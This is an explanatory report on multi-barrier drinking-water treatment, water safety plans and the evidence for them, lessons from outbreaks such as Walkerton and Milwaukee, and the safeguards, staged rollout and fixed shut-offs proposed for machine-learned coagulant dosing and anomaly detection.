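Each fatal outbreak in the Hrudeys' collection had more than one cause, so people missed more than one chance to prevent it. Water engineers try to provide several such chances by putting multiple barriers between the source and the tap. Many utilities now use a water safety plan to decide which barriers they need and to check that each one works.

### How barriers add up

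Hrudey and colleagues count other measures besides treatment as barriers. A utility first protects its source, for example by keeping sewage and livestock away from it. It then treats the water and maintains the pipes to keep contaminants out on the way to the tap. Monitoring and emergency response shorten the time people spend drinking contaminated water after another barrier has failed, although they don't remove pathogens themselves.

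Because log reductions add up, a utility can combine treatment steps to match how contaminated its source is. For a river with an average of 3 *Cryptosporidium* oocysts per litre, Texas requires 5.5-log treatment, according to a figure in the Texas Register, and credits a plant with 3.0-log for coagulation, settling and filtration. The federal rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US regulations, likewise require another 2.5-log from a conventional plant. The eCFR gives 1.0-log credit for bank filtration, in which wells near the river draw its water through sand, if the wells are at least 50 feet (15 metres) away. Ultraviolet light could provide the remaining 1.5-log.

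| Stage | Log reduction | Infectious oocysts left per 1,000 litres |
|---|---|---|
| River water | None | 3,000 |
| Bank filtration | 1.0 | 300 |
| Coagulation, settling and filtration | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Ultraviolet light | 1.5 | 0.0095 |

That leaves one infectious oocyst in about 105,000 litres. A utility that had counted oocysts in the wells instead of the river could not claim the 1.0-log reduction, because its counts would already reflect removal by the sand.

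The total holds only while every step is working. TCEQ (2019), the Texas environmental regulator, gives no removal credit to a plant without continuous coagulation. If the coagulant pump stopped, the plant would therefore lose 3.0-log of credit, and the calculated concentration would rise to one infectious oocyst in every 105 litres. The real loss might be smaller, because the filters would still catch some oocysts. It could also be larger, because the fault can weaken disinfection as well as settling and filtration. Coagulation removes some of the water's colour, and NHMRC's *10.2.1 Short-term evaluation of operational monitoring*, part of Australia's national drinking water guidelines, warns that ultraviolet disinfection becomes ineffective when the water is more coloured than the equipment's design allows.

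### Why independence matters

Suppose two barriers each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both are down together for 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01% of the time, which is about 53 minutes a year.

Now suppose that 10% of each barrier's failures have a cause that disables both barriers. These shared failures occur 0.1% of the time. The remaining failures, 0.9% for each barrier, overlap by chance another 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%, of the time. The total is about 0.11%, or nine and a half hours a year, which is about eleven times the earlier figure. A third barrier would hardly help if the same cause disabled it too, because the 0.1% would remain. The 10% is an assumption, since nobody appears to have published a measured figure for water plants.

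Most of the pathogens that reach consumers in a year can get through in those few hours. Two 3-log barriers that never fail provide 6-log removal together. If a failed barrier removes nothing, the yearly average drops to 3.9-log when failures are independent and to 3.0-log when 10% of them are shared. A utility in this position would gain far more from removing the shared cause than from upgrading one barrier to 4-log.

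| Shared cause | How it can defeat several barriers |
|---|---|
| Storm | Washes pathogens into the source, along with organic matter that uses up coagulant and chlorine |
| Power cut | Stops dosing pumps, ultraviolet lamps and analysers |
| One operator | Neglects the dose, the residual check and the report, as at Walkerton |
| One sensor | Sends the same false reading to the dose controller and the alarm |
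| One controller | Gets several chemical doses wrong because of one fault |

### What goes into a water safety plan

Water safety plans come from the food industry, where manufacturers control the riskiest points in production instead of relying on tests of the finished product. The World Health Organization has recommended them since 2004. At least 93 countries now use them, according to *Implementing risk based approaches to improve drinking water quality in small water* (2023).

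WHO's *Water safety plan manual* (2023) divides water safety planning into ten steps. A utility first forms a team that collectively understands the whole supply and has the authority to change it. The team describes the system from catchment to tap, then lists what could go wrong at each point. WHO distinguishes a hazard, such as oocysts, from a hazardous event that lets it into the water, such as the torn valve seal at Brixham.

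For each event, the team identifies the existing control measures and looks for evidence that they can control the risk, which WHO calls validation. It then scores the remaining risk by multiplying likelihood by severity, each often rated from one to five. In one of WHO's examples, a wall protects a pumping station from floods. The team scores the risk of flooding at 2 × 4 = 8, or medium. Forecasts of higher floods within ten years raise the likelihood to 4 and the score to 16, or high, so the team has to plan a better defence.

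These scores depend on the judgements behind them. The council that supplied Havelock North rated the likelihood of farm animals near its sources as almost certain but the consequences as insignificant. On a five-point scale, that would give a score of 5 (5 × 1), whereas the highest severity rating would have given 25. Taumata Arowai's *Handbook for Preparing a Water Safety Plan* limits this kind of error in New Zealand by always treating the consequences of microbial contamination as catastrophic, so a chlorination failure can never rank as a low risk.

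If a risk is too high, the team writes an improvement plan, which can start with cheap measures. WHO gives the example of a plant with poor chlorine monitoring. Within a month, operators start measuring the chlorine residual by hand three times a day. Within nine months, the plant has a continuous analyser with an alarm, and within 18 months the alarm phones an operator at any hour. Even the manual checks would have been a big improvement at Walkerton, where staff measured the residual about once a week.

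The next step is to monitor each important control measure. The plan specifies who will measure what, where and how often. It also sets a critical limit, beyond which the control measure is no longer working acceptably, and a corrective action to take when a reading crosses that limit.

The utility then verifies the plan as a whole, using laboratory tests, customers' reports and independent audits. The remaining steps cover written procedures for normal operation and emergencies, supporting work such as training, and regular reviews, with extra reviews after an incident or a significant change to the supply. At Milwaukee, a new coagulant would have been a good reason for one.

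### From a turbidity limit to a response

NHMRC's *9.4.3 Critical limits at critical control points* uses the example of filtered turbidity at a plant whose source river may contain *Cryptosporidium*. Each filter has its own continuous turbidity meter, a target below 0.2 NTU and a critical limit of 0.5 NTU. Separate meters matter because clean water from the other filters can mask high turbidity from one filter. If seven filters produce water at 0.1 NTU and an eighth produces the same amount at 0.9 NTU, the combined water measures only 0.2 NTU.

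If the turbidity of the water leaving a filter stays above 0.2 NTU for longer than a set delay, an alarm alerts the operator. NHMRC suggests inspecting the filter, comparing it with the others, and checking the coagulation, raw water and flow rate. The operator may backwash the filter or send less water through it. If this works, there is usually no need to tell the regulator.

If turbidity rises above 0.5 NTU, the operator takes the filter out of service immediately and notifies the health authority or regulator. Depending on how much water has got through, the utility may shut the plant, switch to another source or tell people to boil their water. The plant can also shut down automatically at the critical limit. Once the water is back to normal, staff look for the underlying cause.

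Under these limits, Milwaukee's reading of 0.35 NTU on 18 March 1993 would have triggered only an investigation, while the peak of 1.7 NTU ten days later would have triggered a filter shutdown. Uruguay's national rules differ, setting a critical limit of 0.7 NTU at the filter outlet, according to WHO.

The right delay depends on the barrier. Coliban Water, an Australian utility described in WHO's manual, aims for a pH of 6.0 to 6.5 during coagulation. It alerts operators if the pH stays below 5.8 or above 6.8 for 15 minutes, and shuts the plant automatically if it stays below 5.5 or above 7.0 for 45 minutes. A plant treating 100 litres a second would treat 270,000 litres in that time. A 45-minute delay is easier to justify for coagulation, which has other barriers after it, than for the last barrier before people's taps.

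### Do the plans work?

The most encouraging evidence comes from Iceland, which has legally required this kind of planning since 1995 and where many supplies use unchlorinated groundwater. Maria Gunnarsdóttir and colleagues compared records from before and after utilities adopted their plans. According to the summary by Setty, Kayser and colleagues in *Water quality, compliance, and health outcomes among utilities implementing Water Safety Plans*, diarrhoea fell by 14% overall and declined significantly in five of the seven places studied. High bacterial counts in the water also became less common. But the records covered nearly 12 years on average, and the researchers could not rule out the effects of other changes over that time.

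Setty and colleagues ran a similar study at five places in France and Spain, using about 240,000 manual samples and 1.2 million sensor readings from 2003 to 2015. All the supplies were chlorinated, unlike Iceland's. They generally met water quality limits more often after adopting plans, though two areas showed no change. Three places had illness records and a nearby comparison area without a plan. The table shows cases of gastroenteritis per 1,000 people a year.

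| Place | With a plan: before → after | Comparison area: before → after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First French site | 93.6 → 100.2 | 78.0 → 86.5 | 4% lower |
| Second French site | 126.5 → 111.8 | 102.6 → 89.5 | No significant change |
| Spanish site, adults | 0.174 → 0.276 | 0.449 → 0.448 | 59% higher |

The 4% reduction is weak evidence. Illness also rose at the first French site, but by less than in the comparison area, and the result was barely statistically significant. The Spanish increase is also weak evidence of harm. It was found in hospital records, which probably captured only 1% to 2% of cases, and a single foodborne outbreak could have caused it. The treated water had generally become cleaner over the same period.

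The second French site better illustrates how plans can go wrong. Its team considered the groundwater to be of high quality, so the plan put little emphasis on microbes. Local politics also favoured using less chlorine. Turbidity and bacterial counts rose after the plan took effect. As at Havelock North, confidence in the source may have kept people from examining the main risk closely enough.

The effects of a plan are also hard to separate from those of the equipment a utility buys while carrying it out. The Spanish plant added reverse osmosis, which forces water through a very fine membrane, at about the same time as it completed its plan. Suez, the company that ran the supplies, partly funded the study, and its staff helped to design and analyse it. The unfavourable results make Suez's involvement less worrying, but an independent trial would be better.

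Ordinary stomach illness may be the wrong measure of a water safety plan, because most of it spreads between people or through food, whereas a plan mainly guards against rare outbreaks. If each supply would have one outbreak a century without a plan, the expected total for five supplies over six years would be only 0.3 outbreaks. A study of that size could not show whether plans prevent outbreaks. For now, the evidence that plans improve routine operation is better than the evidence that they prevent disease.

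Small supplies probably have the most to gain from water safety plans. *Implementing risk based approaches* reports that faecal contamination is 11 times as common in small Nordic supplies as in large ones. This difference led to a Nordic project on small supplies, which the Nordic Council of Ministers (2026) supported from 2019 to 2025. But planning takes time that small suppliers may not have. Managers surveyed at Suez's utilities estimated that a plan takes 10.5 person-months to set up and four a year to maintain. Someone running a village supply alone would need a much simpler plan.

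### When a plan becomes paperwork

Hrudey and colleagues warn that too much emphasis on administering risk management, without practical knowledge of what goes wrong, "can itself be a hazard". For example, Havelock North's contamination procedure was missing, and South West Water did not use its policy on valve inspections. In both cases, paperwork may have made the supply look safer than it was.

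Supporters of planning recognise that it can become a formality. WHO tells utilities not to write plans just to "tick boxes". In the Walkerton Inquiry's *The Management of Municipal Water Systems*, O'Connor said he did not want operational plans to become "a whole new layer of paperwork". He proposed letting each utility choose the form of its own plan, but also wanted independent audits and a commitment from senior managers to keep improving.

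Iceland's experience supports this reply. *Icelandic experience with water safety plans* examined 16 utilities serving about two-thirds of the country's population. Setty and colleagues report that better plans were associated with frequent internal and external audits, staff who understood the plan, training for field workers, and cooperation between senior managers and health authorities. This is only a correlation, and well-run utilities may be more likely both to have better plans and to follow these practices.

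Audits help only if auditors check more than documents. An auditor might have approved South West Water's policy after reading it, but asking to see a few valves would have revealed that nobody was inspecting them. WHO recommends field visits for this reason. Someone also needs the power to enforce the findings, which Havelock North's assessors lacked.

### Where a learned controller fits

A learned system that sets the coagulant dose would be part of a control measure, so the team would have to validate and monitor it like any other. It is harder to validate than a written formula, because good results in past conditions are weak evidence of how it will perform in conditions outside its training data. The Arequipa model was designed for raw water below 150 NTU. A plan for that plant could therefore treat higher turbidity as a hazardous event and require operators to go back to jar tests.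 Retraining the model would be a significant change and a reason to review the plan.

WHO also advises teams to check whether an improvement creates new risks. Its example is a backup generator whose fuel could leak into an underground water tank. A learned controller could create a less visible risk by connecting barriers that used to be separate.

Suppose a plant sets its coagulant dose from raw-water quality, its chlorine dose from the measured residual, and its backwash times from each filter's turbidity. A fault in one of these controls leaves the other two working. The utility then replaces all three with one model that relies heavily on raw-water turbidity. If the turbidity sensor gets stuck on a low value during a storm, the model may add too little coagulant, delay backwashing and lower the chlorine dose.

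Such a model could make each barrier more reliable and still make the supply less safe. In the earlier example, each of two barriers failed 1% of the time, 10% of the failures were shared, and both barriers were down together 0.11% of the time. If the model cut each barrier's failure rate to 0.5% but raised the shared portion to 50%, both barriers would be down together about 0.25% of the time, more than twice as often as before. At that failure rate, the model would reduce simultaneous failures only if the shared portion stayed below about 21%.

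A filter shut-off with its own turbidity meter and a fixed limit of 0.5 NTU would still work in this storm, because it would not depend on the raw-water sensor or the model. It would lose that independence if the utility also let the model correct the meter's readings before they reached the shut-off.

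## Whether automation would have prevented these failures

An automatic filter shut-off with its own meter is about the simplest automation a treatment plant can have. A similar device, triggered by low chlorine, would have been enough to prevent the outbreak at Walkerton. At Flint, officials had decided not to use a corrosion inhibitor, so no controller could have added it.

Four questions help to judge what an automated system would have achieved. What information existed at the time? Which instruments could the system have read, and which pumps or valves could it have controlled? Would any of those actions have protected people? Would the staff in charge have let the system act, or acted on its warning themselves?

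The table applies these questions to four kinds of automation. The last kind, learned anomaly detection, is software that models normal conditions from past data and flags departures from them. The judgement on a shut-off at Walkerton comes from an inquiry, and the others are inferences from the case records.

| Case | Fixed alarm with shut-off | Conventional feedback control | Learned dose prediction | Learned anomaly detection |
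|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkerton | Would have prevented the outbreak | Only with stronger bleach | No reliable records to learn from | Adds little to a fixed limit |
| Milwaukee | Probably a much smaller outbreak | Possibly, with a working charge monitor | Probably no help | Perhaps an earlier warning |
| Flint | No sensor for lead at taps | No inhibitor to adjust | No help, and possibly harmful | Perhaps earlier notice of complaints |
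| Havelock North | Useful only after adding treatment | No treatment to control | No treatment to control | Perhaps a warning about the source |
| Jackson | Could have worsened the loss of pressure | Could not replace failing equipment | Could not replace failing equipment | Mostly faults that staff already knew about |
| Sydney | Filter alarms would probably have stayed silent | Little effect | Little effect | More alarms, or a better explanation of them |

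### Where a fixed alarm would have worked

O'Connor found that continuous monitors at Well 5 would have prevented the Walkerton outbreak, and the pumping figures support this. Contaminants take time to use up chlorine, so a reading taken too soon after dosing can be too high. For a shut-off to be reliable, the monitor might therefore have had to test water 15 minutes after chlorine was added. The well could supply 1.8 million litres a day, according to the National Academies account, so about 19,000 litres would have got past in that time, before the pump stopped. After restarting on 13 May, the well ran for 47 hours, long enough to pump about 3.5 million litres.

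The diluted bleach would have limited what feedback control could do. A learned system would have had almost no real data to learn from, because staff had invented most of the chlorine readings and the Walkerton Inquiry found only 16 turbidity readings for Well 5 in more than 20 years. An analyser would have supplied better data, but a fixed limit on its readings would have stopped the pump without a learned system.

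Fixed devices also work against chemical overdoses, though not perfectly. At Camelford, a shut-off triggered by low pH could have closed the works soon after the delivery began. But it would probably also have tripped that morning, when the lime pump failed. When it tripped again that evening, staff might have blamed the lime again and restarted the supply.

Milwaukee is a less certain case. The outbreak's investigators recommended filter alarms and rapid shutdown but did not estimate how many illnesses these would have prevented. The 0.3 NTU limit that the city later adopted would have been triggered at the southern plant by 18 March, but the northern plant's water may have reached 0.45 NTU that spring, so the same limit could have closed filters at both plants. A limit of 0.5 NTU would have stopped the southern plant by 28 March at the latest and probably left the northern one running.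 Visitors who fell ill had arrived on 13 consecutive days, the last eight of them after 28 March.

Probably no one would have chosen such a limit in 1993. The legal limit was 5.0 NTU, and a shut-off set at that level would never have tripped. Even a shut-off with a strict limit can miss an outbreak. In 1987 an estimated 13,000 people in Carrollton, Georgia, fell ill with cryptosporidiosis even though the treated water did not have high turbidity (National Academies).

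A feedback controller that responded only to turbidity could have made Milwaukee's problem worse by adding coagulant when there was already too much. Feedback from the streaming-current monitor might have worked if staff had installed it correctly.

A dose-prediction model would have been in a worse position because nearly all its records would have come from years of using alum. The plant had used polyaluminium chloride for about six months and measured treated turbidity three times a day, which gives roughly 540 results, none from a spring thaw. The raw water's turbidity and temperature would also have helped little, since they did not predict the failure.

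### Where there was little to control

At Flint, an interlock could have stopped the plant whenever the orthophosphate pump stopped, but only if an engineer had specified orthophosphate. The plant had not treated the city's everyday supply since 1967, so it had no useful records for training a dose model. A model set to reduce disinfection by-products might have recommended the same chloride-based coagulant that operators chose, since nothing in its data would have shown the effect on lead pipes. The ratio of chloride to sulphate would have been a clear warning, even without a learned system.

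Havelock North's water was untreated, so there was no treatment process to automate. Chlorination would probably have prevented most of the illness, but that benefit would have come from the treatment rather than from automation. If the town had chlorinated its water, an automatic shut-off for low chlorine would have added useful protection, because the town could also draw water from Hastings.

In Jackson, automatically shutting off filters when turbidity was high could have done harm, because the city had no spare supply. Losing the filters would have lowered the pressure further and let dirty water into the leaking pipes. Software that predicts equipment failures might have given some warning of a failing pump, but inspectors had been reporting staff shortages for years, and a warning would not have provided the staff to repair it.

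In Sydney, turbidity in the treated water never exceeded 0.3 NTU, so a filter alarm set at that level would not have sounded. More sensitive detection would have given officials more positive results when they could not interpret the ones they already had. A learned model might have been more useful for explaining the results, since positive samples depended partly on whether the plant drew warm or cold water from the reservoir. But before the crisis, the laboratory could test at most ten samples a week, which is very little data for finding that pattern.

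### What trials of learned dosing show

None of the recent trials described here tested a learned system during an outbreak. Most measured how accurately a model predicted a dose or the turbidity of settled water. The review *Machine learning paradigms in natural and engineered water systems* finds that many studies of machine learning in water are still proofs of concept and that their models rarely connect to operating decisions.

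The Arequipa model from Peru predicts settled turbidity from jar tests. It had an R² of 0.92 on its training data, meaning it accounted for 92% of the variation in turbidity. On test data kept out of training, R² fell to 0.76 and the typical error rose from 0.11 to 0.19 NTU (Gonzales Medina and colleagues). That is accurate enough to be useful at a plant aiming for settled water below 2 NTU. But the model was least accurate at high peaks, and the plant trials ran from March to August 2023, so they missed the river's worst months, January and February.

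*Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Settled Water Turbidity for Optimizing Alum Dosage* (2026) reports a similar R², 0.79, from 7,975 hourly records at Sri Lanka's Ambathale plant. The researchers trained the model on the first 80% of the year's records and tested it on the rest, roughly the last ten weeks of 2024. The test resembles real use fairly well but covers only one part of the year. The average error was 0.32 NTU, and the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, was 0.52 NTU. If the errors were normally distributed, the root mean square error would be about 0.40 NTU, so the model probably made some unusually large errors.

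The Sri Lankan model is meant to help operators compare doses, which is harder than predicting turbidity. Operators tend to add more alum when water is difficult to treat. If the model has no measurement of what made the water difficult, such as organic matter, it may associate high doses with poor results and recommend too little alum. Jar tests largely avoid this problem because technicians try several doses on the same water.

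Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model*, also used jar tests. Their system, developed in Taiwan, chooses the dose and the mixing speed. In on-site evaluations, it used 33.7% less coagulant and 81.4% less energy for mixing. These savings do not show how well the plant would remove oocysts in a storm.

Evidence from systems that set the dose themselves is scarcer. RLCore's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* describes software that adjusts the coagulant dose at a Canadian plant within limits that operators manage. The software uses reinforcement learning, which means it improves its decisions using scores for their results. The company reports that chemical costs fell by 13% and the average response time fell from 12 hours to one. These are the vendor's own figures. The plant also filters its water through ultrafiltration membranes,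 which block oocysts when intact even if the coagulant dose is wrong, so the trial provides little evidence about a sand-filter plant like Milwaukee's.

*Optimizing multi-barrier drinking water treatment* (2025) provides the most relevant test of poor source water. It describes a learned simulator of a whole treatment process, which was checked at two full-scale plants. When a standard measure of organic pollution exceeded 7 mg/L in the source, the simulator helped keep it below the limit of 3 mg/L in the treated water. This result is encouraging because organic matter may have upset coagulation at Milwaukee, but it does not cover a sudden thaw or a new coagulant.

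Learned control of chlorine is at an earlier stage. In *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a simulated pipe network with five places to add chlorine and 17 chlorine sensors. To save computing time, they trained the controllers mainly on a neural network that imitates the simulator, then checked the best ones on the simulator. The controllers outperformed a standard reinforcement-learning method.

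The simulation includes occasional bursts of pathogens or organic matter, which the controllers cannot detect directly. Because these bursts occur at random, Monsia and colleagues left infection risk out of the training goals and assessed it only at the end. They trained the controllers to use little chlorine, spread it evenly, avoid sudden changes in dosing and keep concentrations within limits. A controller could do well on all four goals in ordinary conditions and still respond badly to a storm like Walkerton's.

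Researchers use simulations partly because experimenting on a working water supply is dangerous. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (Coblin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes models of a municipal treatment plant built from its past sensor data. The models are meant to let developers choose a learning system's settings before connecting it to the plant. They produced realistic long simulations, but the researchers call the work a proof of concept and say that important practical problems remain.

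### Why test results can look better than they are

How researchers divide their data can change a model's apparent accuracy. Suppose they randomly assign 80% of hourly records to training and 20% to testing. For any test hour, the chance that at least one of the two adjacent hours is in the training data is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. Water quality usually changes little from one hour to the next, so the model can score well by filling small gaps in storms it was trained on, whereas in a working plant it would have to predict water quality in new storms.

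In *Enhancing coagulation prediction in water treatment*, Zhang, Taylor and colleagues tested 14 models on more than 3,000 samples collected over three years at a Texas plant. The models were more accurate when the data were split into training and test sets at random than when they were split by date, which better resembles real use.

Jar-test data can cause the same problem. The Arequipa records contain six jars for each batch of raw water. If researchers split the jars at random, a model may be tested on one jar after training on the other five from the same batch. Keeping all six in either the training set or the test set would give a more accurate measure of the model's performance.

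Researchers can also divide records into blocks of consecutive readings and test the model on each block in turn. Jakovljevic (2024) used this method on models that predict turbidity and reported an average error as low as 0.044 NTU on separate production data. Models tuned this way usually performed at least as well as those tuned on a single held-out block.

A model trained to match operators' doses can also get a high score by copying their habits, good or bad. Huang and colleagues criticise this kind of imitation because operators differ and often overdose to be safe. Fouchal, Merabet and colleagues, in *Modeling Coagulant Dosage in Water Treatment Plant*, fitted nine models to the alum doses recorded at an Algerian plant. Their 1,345 daily samples span about 2,000 days, so about a third of the days are missing. If staff were most likely to skip samples during emergencies, the models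 would have learned least about the hardest days.

Averages can hide failures too. A model with an error of 0.1 NTU for 98% of the year and 2 NTU for the other 2% has an average error of only 0.14 NTU. But it is badly wrong for about a week, which could be during the storm.

### When conditions change

These weaknesses matter because seven of the nine failures compared earlier followed a sudden change in the weather or in how the plant operated. Such changes often cause distribution shift, so a learned system may become less accurate when accuracy matters most.

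Zhang and colleagues addressed this by scoring how closely new water resembles the water in the training data. Their system uses the score to choose among three models. Operators could also use a low score as a signal to go back to jar tests.

The score can detect a change only if it appears in the model's inputs. At Milwaukee, the raw water's turbidity and temperature might have resembled the training data while organic matter, which the model did not measure, used up the coagulant. The new coagulant was an even larger change, and it would not have affected the raw-water readings. Staff knew about the new coagulant, so a simple rule could have required them to stop using the model until they had retrained and tested it.

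Operators sometimes know about a change before any sensor can detect it. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes an operator who knows that the load on a plant is about to rise when the software has no information about it. The operators at North Battleford similarly knew that they had just emptied the settling unit. A dose model that received only river readings would have kept setting doses as though the unit were working normally.

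### Combining weak signals

The case for anomaly detection is stronger than the case for learned dosing. Several signs that are weak evidence separately can together justify action, and a computer can check them all continuously. Suppose contamination is present on one day in 1,000. Heavy rain is five times as common on contaminated days as on other days. Rising complaints and a slow drift in turbidity are each ten times as common. Any one sign alone raises the chance of contamination to at most 1%. All three together raise it to 33%, if the signs occur independently of one another on both contaminated and uncontaminated days.

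Complaints and turbidity readings may not be independent, because people complain when water looks cloudy. If the complaints add no information beyond the turbidity reading, the chance is only about 5%. A machine-learning system could in principle estimate this overlap from data, but a utility that has one outbreak a century will have no examples of its own. Its software can learn to detect unusual days, but it can't learn which of them are dangerous unless many utilities pool their records.

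The Milwaukee outbreak best supports this approach. Turbidity was rising and complaints to the waterworks had increased markedly, but nobody analysed them together. According to the National Academies account, later research suggested that sales of diarrhoea medicine could also give an early warning. The city issued its boil-water notice just two days after reports of illness reached the health department, so an automatic alert to the department in late March might have saved several days. The same alert sent only to the waterworks might have achieved little, because operators already knew about the turbidity and the water met the legal limit.

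At Walkerton, people combined the warning signs themselves. On 19 May a school administrator told the health unit that 25 pupils were absent. The sick children came from different classes, and she suspected the water. The health unit asked Stan Koebel, who said the water was fine. Software could have counted the absences faster, but like the health unit, it would not have had the laboratory results unless someone had connected it to them. A fixed rule that sent every positive *E. coli* result to health officials would have exposed the problem by 17 May, two days before Koebel misled them.

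People did not always act on clear evidence. On the evening of 22 May, an environment ministry officer saw the laboratory report showing a high *E. coli* count but did not immediately tell his supervisor or the health unit. He apparently thought the boil-water notice meant the matter was no longer urgent.

In the outbreaks that Wu and colleagues classified, people failed to act adequately on a warning more often than they failed to recognise one. Better detection might have helped with the failures to recognise a warning, but probably not with most of the failures to act. Some people may have hesitated because the evidence was weak, and a well-tested system could have made it more convincing. That argument is weak for Havelock North, where nobody followed up a researcher's question about the town's high rate of positive *E. coli* results.

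## Conditions for letting learned systems make dosing and monitoring decisions

A utility that decides to use a learned system can choose safeguards for it based on past failures. Most of these safeguards are outside the model and would also benefit plants that don't use one.

### Requirements drawn from the failures

| Requirement | Case that supports it |
|---|---|
| A shut-off with its own sensor, which the model cannot adjust or override | Walkerton, where a chlorine monitor with a shut-off would have prevented the outbreak |
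| Fixed limits on the dose and on how fast it can change | Hooper Bay, where an unreliable control system helped fluoride reach 150 mg/L |
| Sensors in more than one place, on separate sample lines | Camelford, where a badly placed pH monitor registered only a small part of the overdose |
| A fallback that staff have already tested | Jackson, where operators could not respond properly when a flood changed the water's chemistry |
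| Checks on the records used for training | Walkerton, where staff invented chlorine readings for more than 20 years |
| Reassessment after any change of source, coagulant or equipment | Flint's new river, Milwaukee's new coagulant and North Battleford's repaired settling unit |
| A named person who can stop the supply at any hour | Milwaukee, where operators saw the highest turbidity in a decade and kept the plant running |

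Keeping the shut-off separate depends partly on software permissions. The model's account on the SCADA system should not be able to change alarm limits, time delays or sensor calibrations. Nasby recommends that SCADA systems control who can change alarm settings, log every change and check the settings automatically. Operators sometimes need to silence a faulty alarm temporarily, and the system should require authorisation and keep a record when they do.

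A learned monitoring system can raise an alarm or request an extra sample, but it should not be able to silence a fixed alarm or cancel a required sample. An unnecessary sample costs the utility a little money, whereas wrongly cancelling one could hide an outbreak. But operators would learn to ignore the system's alarms if it raised too many, so the utility should track how many turn out to be real.

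Some false records, such as Walkerton's identical chlorine readings, are easy to find. Staff can find others by dividing the chemical used in a month by the volume of water treated and comparing the result with the recorded dose. At Walkerton, the calculated dose would have been too low to leave the residuals staff recorded.

### A coagulant model in a storm

This example plant is invented, and its thresholds are illustrations, not recommended settings. The plant treats 100 litres of river water a second through eight filters. Water takes three hours to pass through the settling basin, and a tank of treated water holds six hours' supply. A learned model sets the coagulant dose, normally 30 mg/L, and the pump delivers that dose without an operator's approval.

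| Check | Illustrative threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Raw-water sensors | Two turbidity meters differ by more than 20%, or one reading stays frozen for 10 minutes | The fallback takes over the dose |
| Familiar conditions | Turbidity above 150 NTU, or more organic matter than in any training record | The fallback takes over the dose |
| Size of dose | Below 15 or above 60 mg/L | A separate controller holds the dose at the limit |
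| Speed of change | More than 5 mg/L in 15 minutes | The same controller slows the change |
| Filter alarm | Above 0.2 NTU for 15 minutes | The operator investigates |
| Filter shut-off | Above 0.5 NTU for 5 minutes | The filter's own meter closes it |

A limit on how fast the dose can change slows correct adjustments as well as wrong ones, so the utility has to set it using records of the storms that raised turbidity fastest. Suppose heavy rain begins at midnight and the river's turbidity rises from 10 to 90 NTU by 1 am. The model then recommends a coagulant dose of 50 mg/L, but the controller lets the dose rise by only 20 mg/L an hour, so it does not reach 50 mg/L until 2 am.

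At 2:30 am, organic matter rises above the highest level in the training data. The model's dose may still be right, but nobody has evidence that it is, so the fallback takes over. The plant switches to a table of doses that engineers prepared from jar tests on earlier storm water. Holding the last dose would be simpler, but it would be a poor fallback while the river's water quality is getting worse. The plant also halves its flow, which gives the flocs longer to settle. The storage tank can make up the difference for 12 hours before the town runs short of water.

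The system phones the operator on call, then a second person if the operator does not respond within 10 minutes. The operator's screen shows why the model lost control and how the dose has changed since midnight. The operator starts a jar test, which takes more than an hour.

Improving the dose cannot correct the more than a million litres of water already in the settling basin. At 4:10 am the alarm on one filter sounds. Half an hour later, the water leaving that filter has been above 0.5 NTU for five minutes, and the filter's turbidity meter triggers its closure. About 1,900 litres have passed through in that time. If the plant's flow stayed the same, each remaining filter would suddenly receive 14% more water, which could dislodge particles. The shut-off signal therefore also cuts the plant's inflow by an eighth.

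The operator notifies the health authority immediately. If a second filter closes, the operator stops the plant without a manager's permission. The tank still holds about five hours' supply at that point. The named person then decides with health officials whether to tell customers to boil their water.

Milwaukee's water might have passed every input check, in which case the filter alarm and shut-off would have been the first protections to respond. A town without storage or a second source would also have much less time than the town in this example.

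### Introducing a model in stages

A utility can give a model control gradually. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is guidance from nine cybersecurity agencies in seven countries, including CISA in the US, on using AI in the computers that run physical equipment (operational technology). It recommends trying AI first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems that are not in production, and only then in the working plant.

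In the first stage, engineers test the model offline on past records of whole storms that were held back from training. They also simulate faults like those in earlier failures, such as a turbidity meter stuck on a low value, coagulant delivered at half strength or a settling unit that has just restarted. The plant passes if its other protections respond before unsafe water reaches the storage tank, even if the model sometimes chooses the wrong dose.

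The next stage is silent running, in which the model receives live data but nobody acts on its output. This stage should last at least a year so that it covers the river's worst months, which the Arequipa trials missed. Staff can use it to find failed sensors and absurd doses, but they can't observe what the model's dose would have done to the water, because the plant used the operator's dose. They can partly estimate this by testing both doses in jars.

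In the advisory stage, the model recommends a dose and an operator decides. Operators may usually accept the recommendations because they are good or because they have stopped checking them. A better test of the model is to have operators write down their own dose before they see the model's, and to compare the two with jar tests when they differ.

Limited closed-loop use could begin by letting the model adjust the dose within 10% of the operator's setting, and only while staff are present. A plant with two parallel treatment lines can let the model control one and use the other for comparison. The utility can widen the limits after the model has handled real storms, and should return the model to an earlier stage after a change of coagulant or water source.

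Real storms alone cannot provide enough evidence that a model is reliable. If a model handles ten storms without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 storms without a failure, or 30 years at a plant with ten storms a year. Simulated faults and records from other plants can help, but they may not resemble the next emergency. This is the main reason to keep the fixed shut-off however well the model performs.

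### How automation can erode operators' skills

The fallback in the storm example depends on an operator who can run a jar test and choose a dose at 3 am. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial operators, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation can undermine this ability. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to handle the rare problems the machine cannot. But people lose skills they do not use, and they are poor at monitoring a process that rarely goes wrong.

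Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. A coagulant model might raise the dose a little every hour as river water quality worsens, keeping the treated water normal until the dose reaches its limit. The operator would then take over when the plant had little room for error.

Bainbridge pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant learned their skills by running it manually, which their replacements will not have done. A learned system may therefore look safer in its first few years at a utility than it will be once the experienced staff retire.

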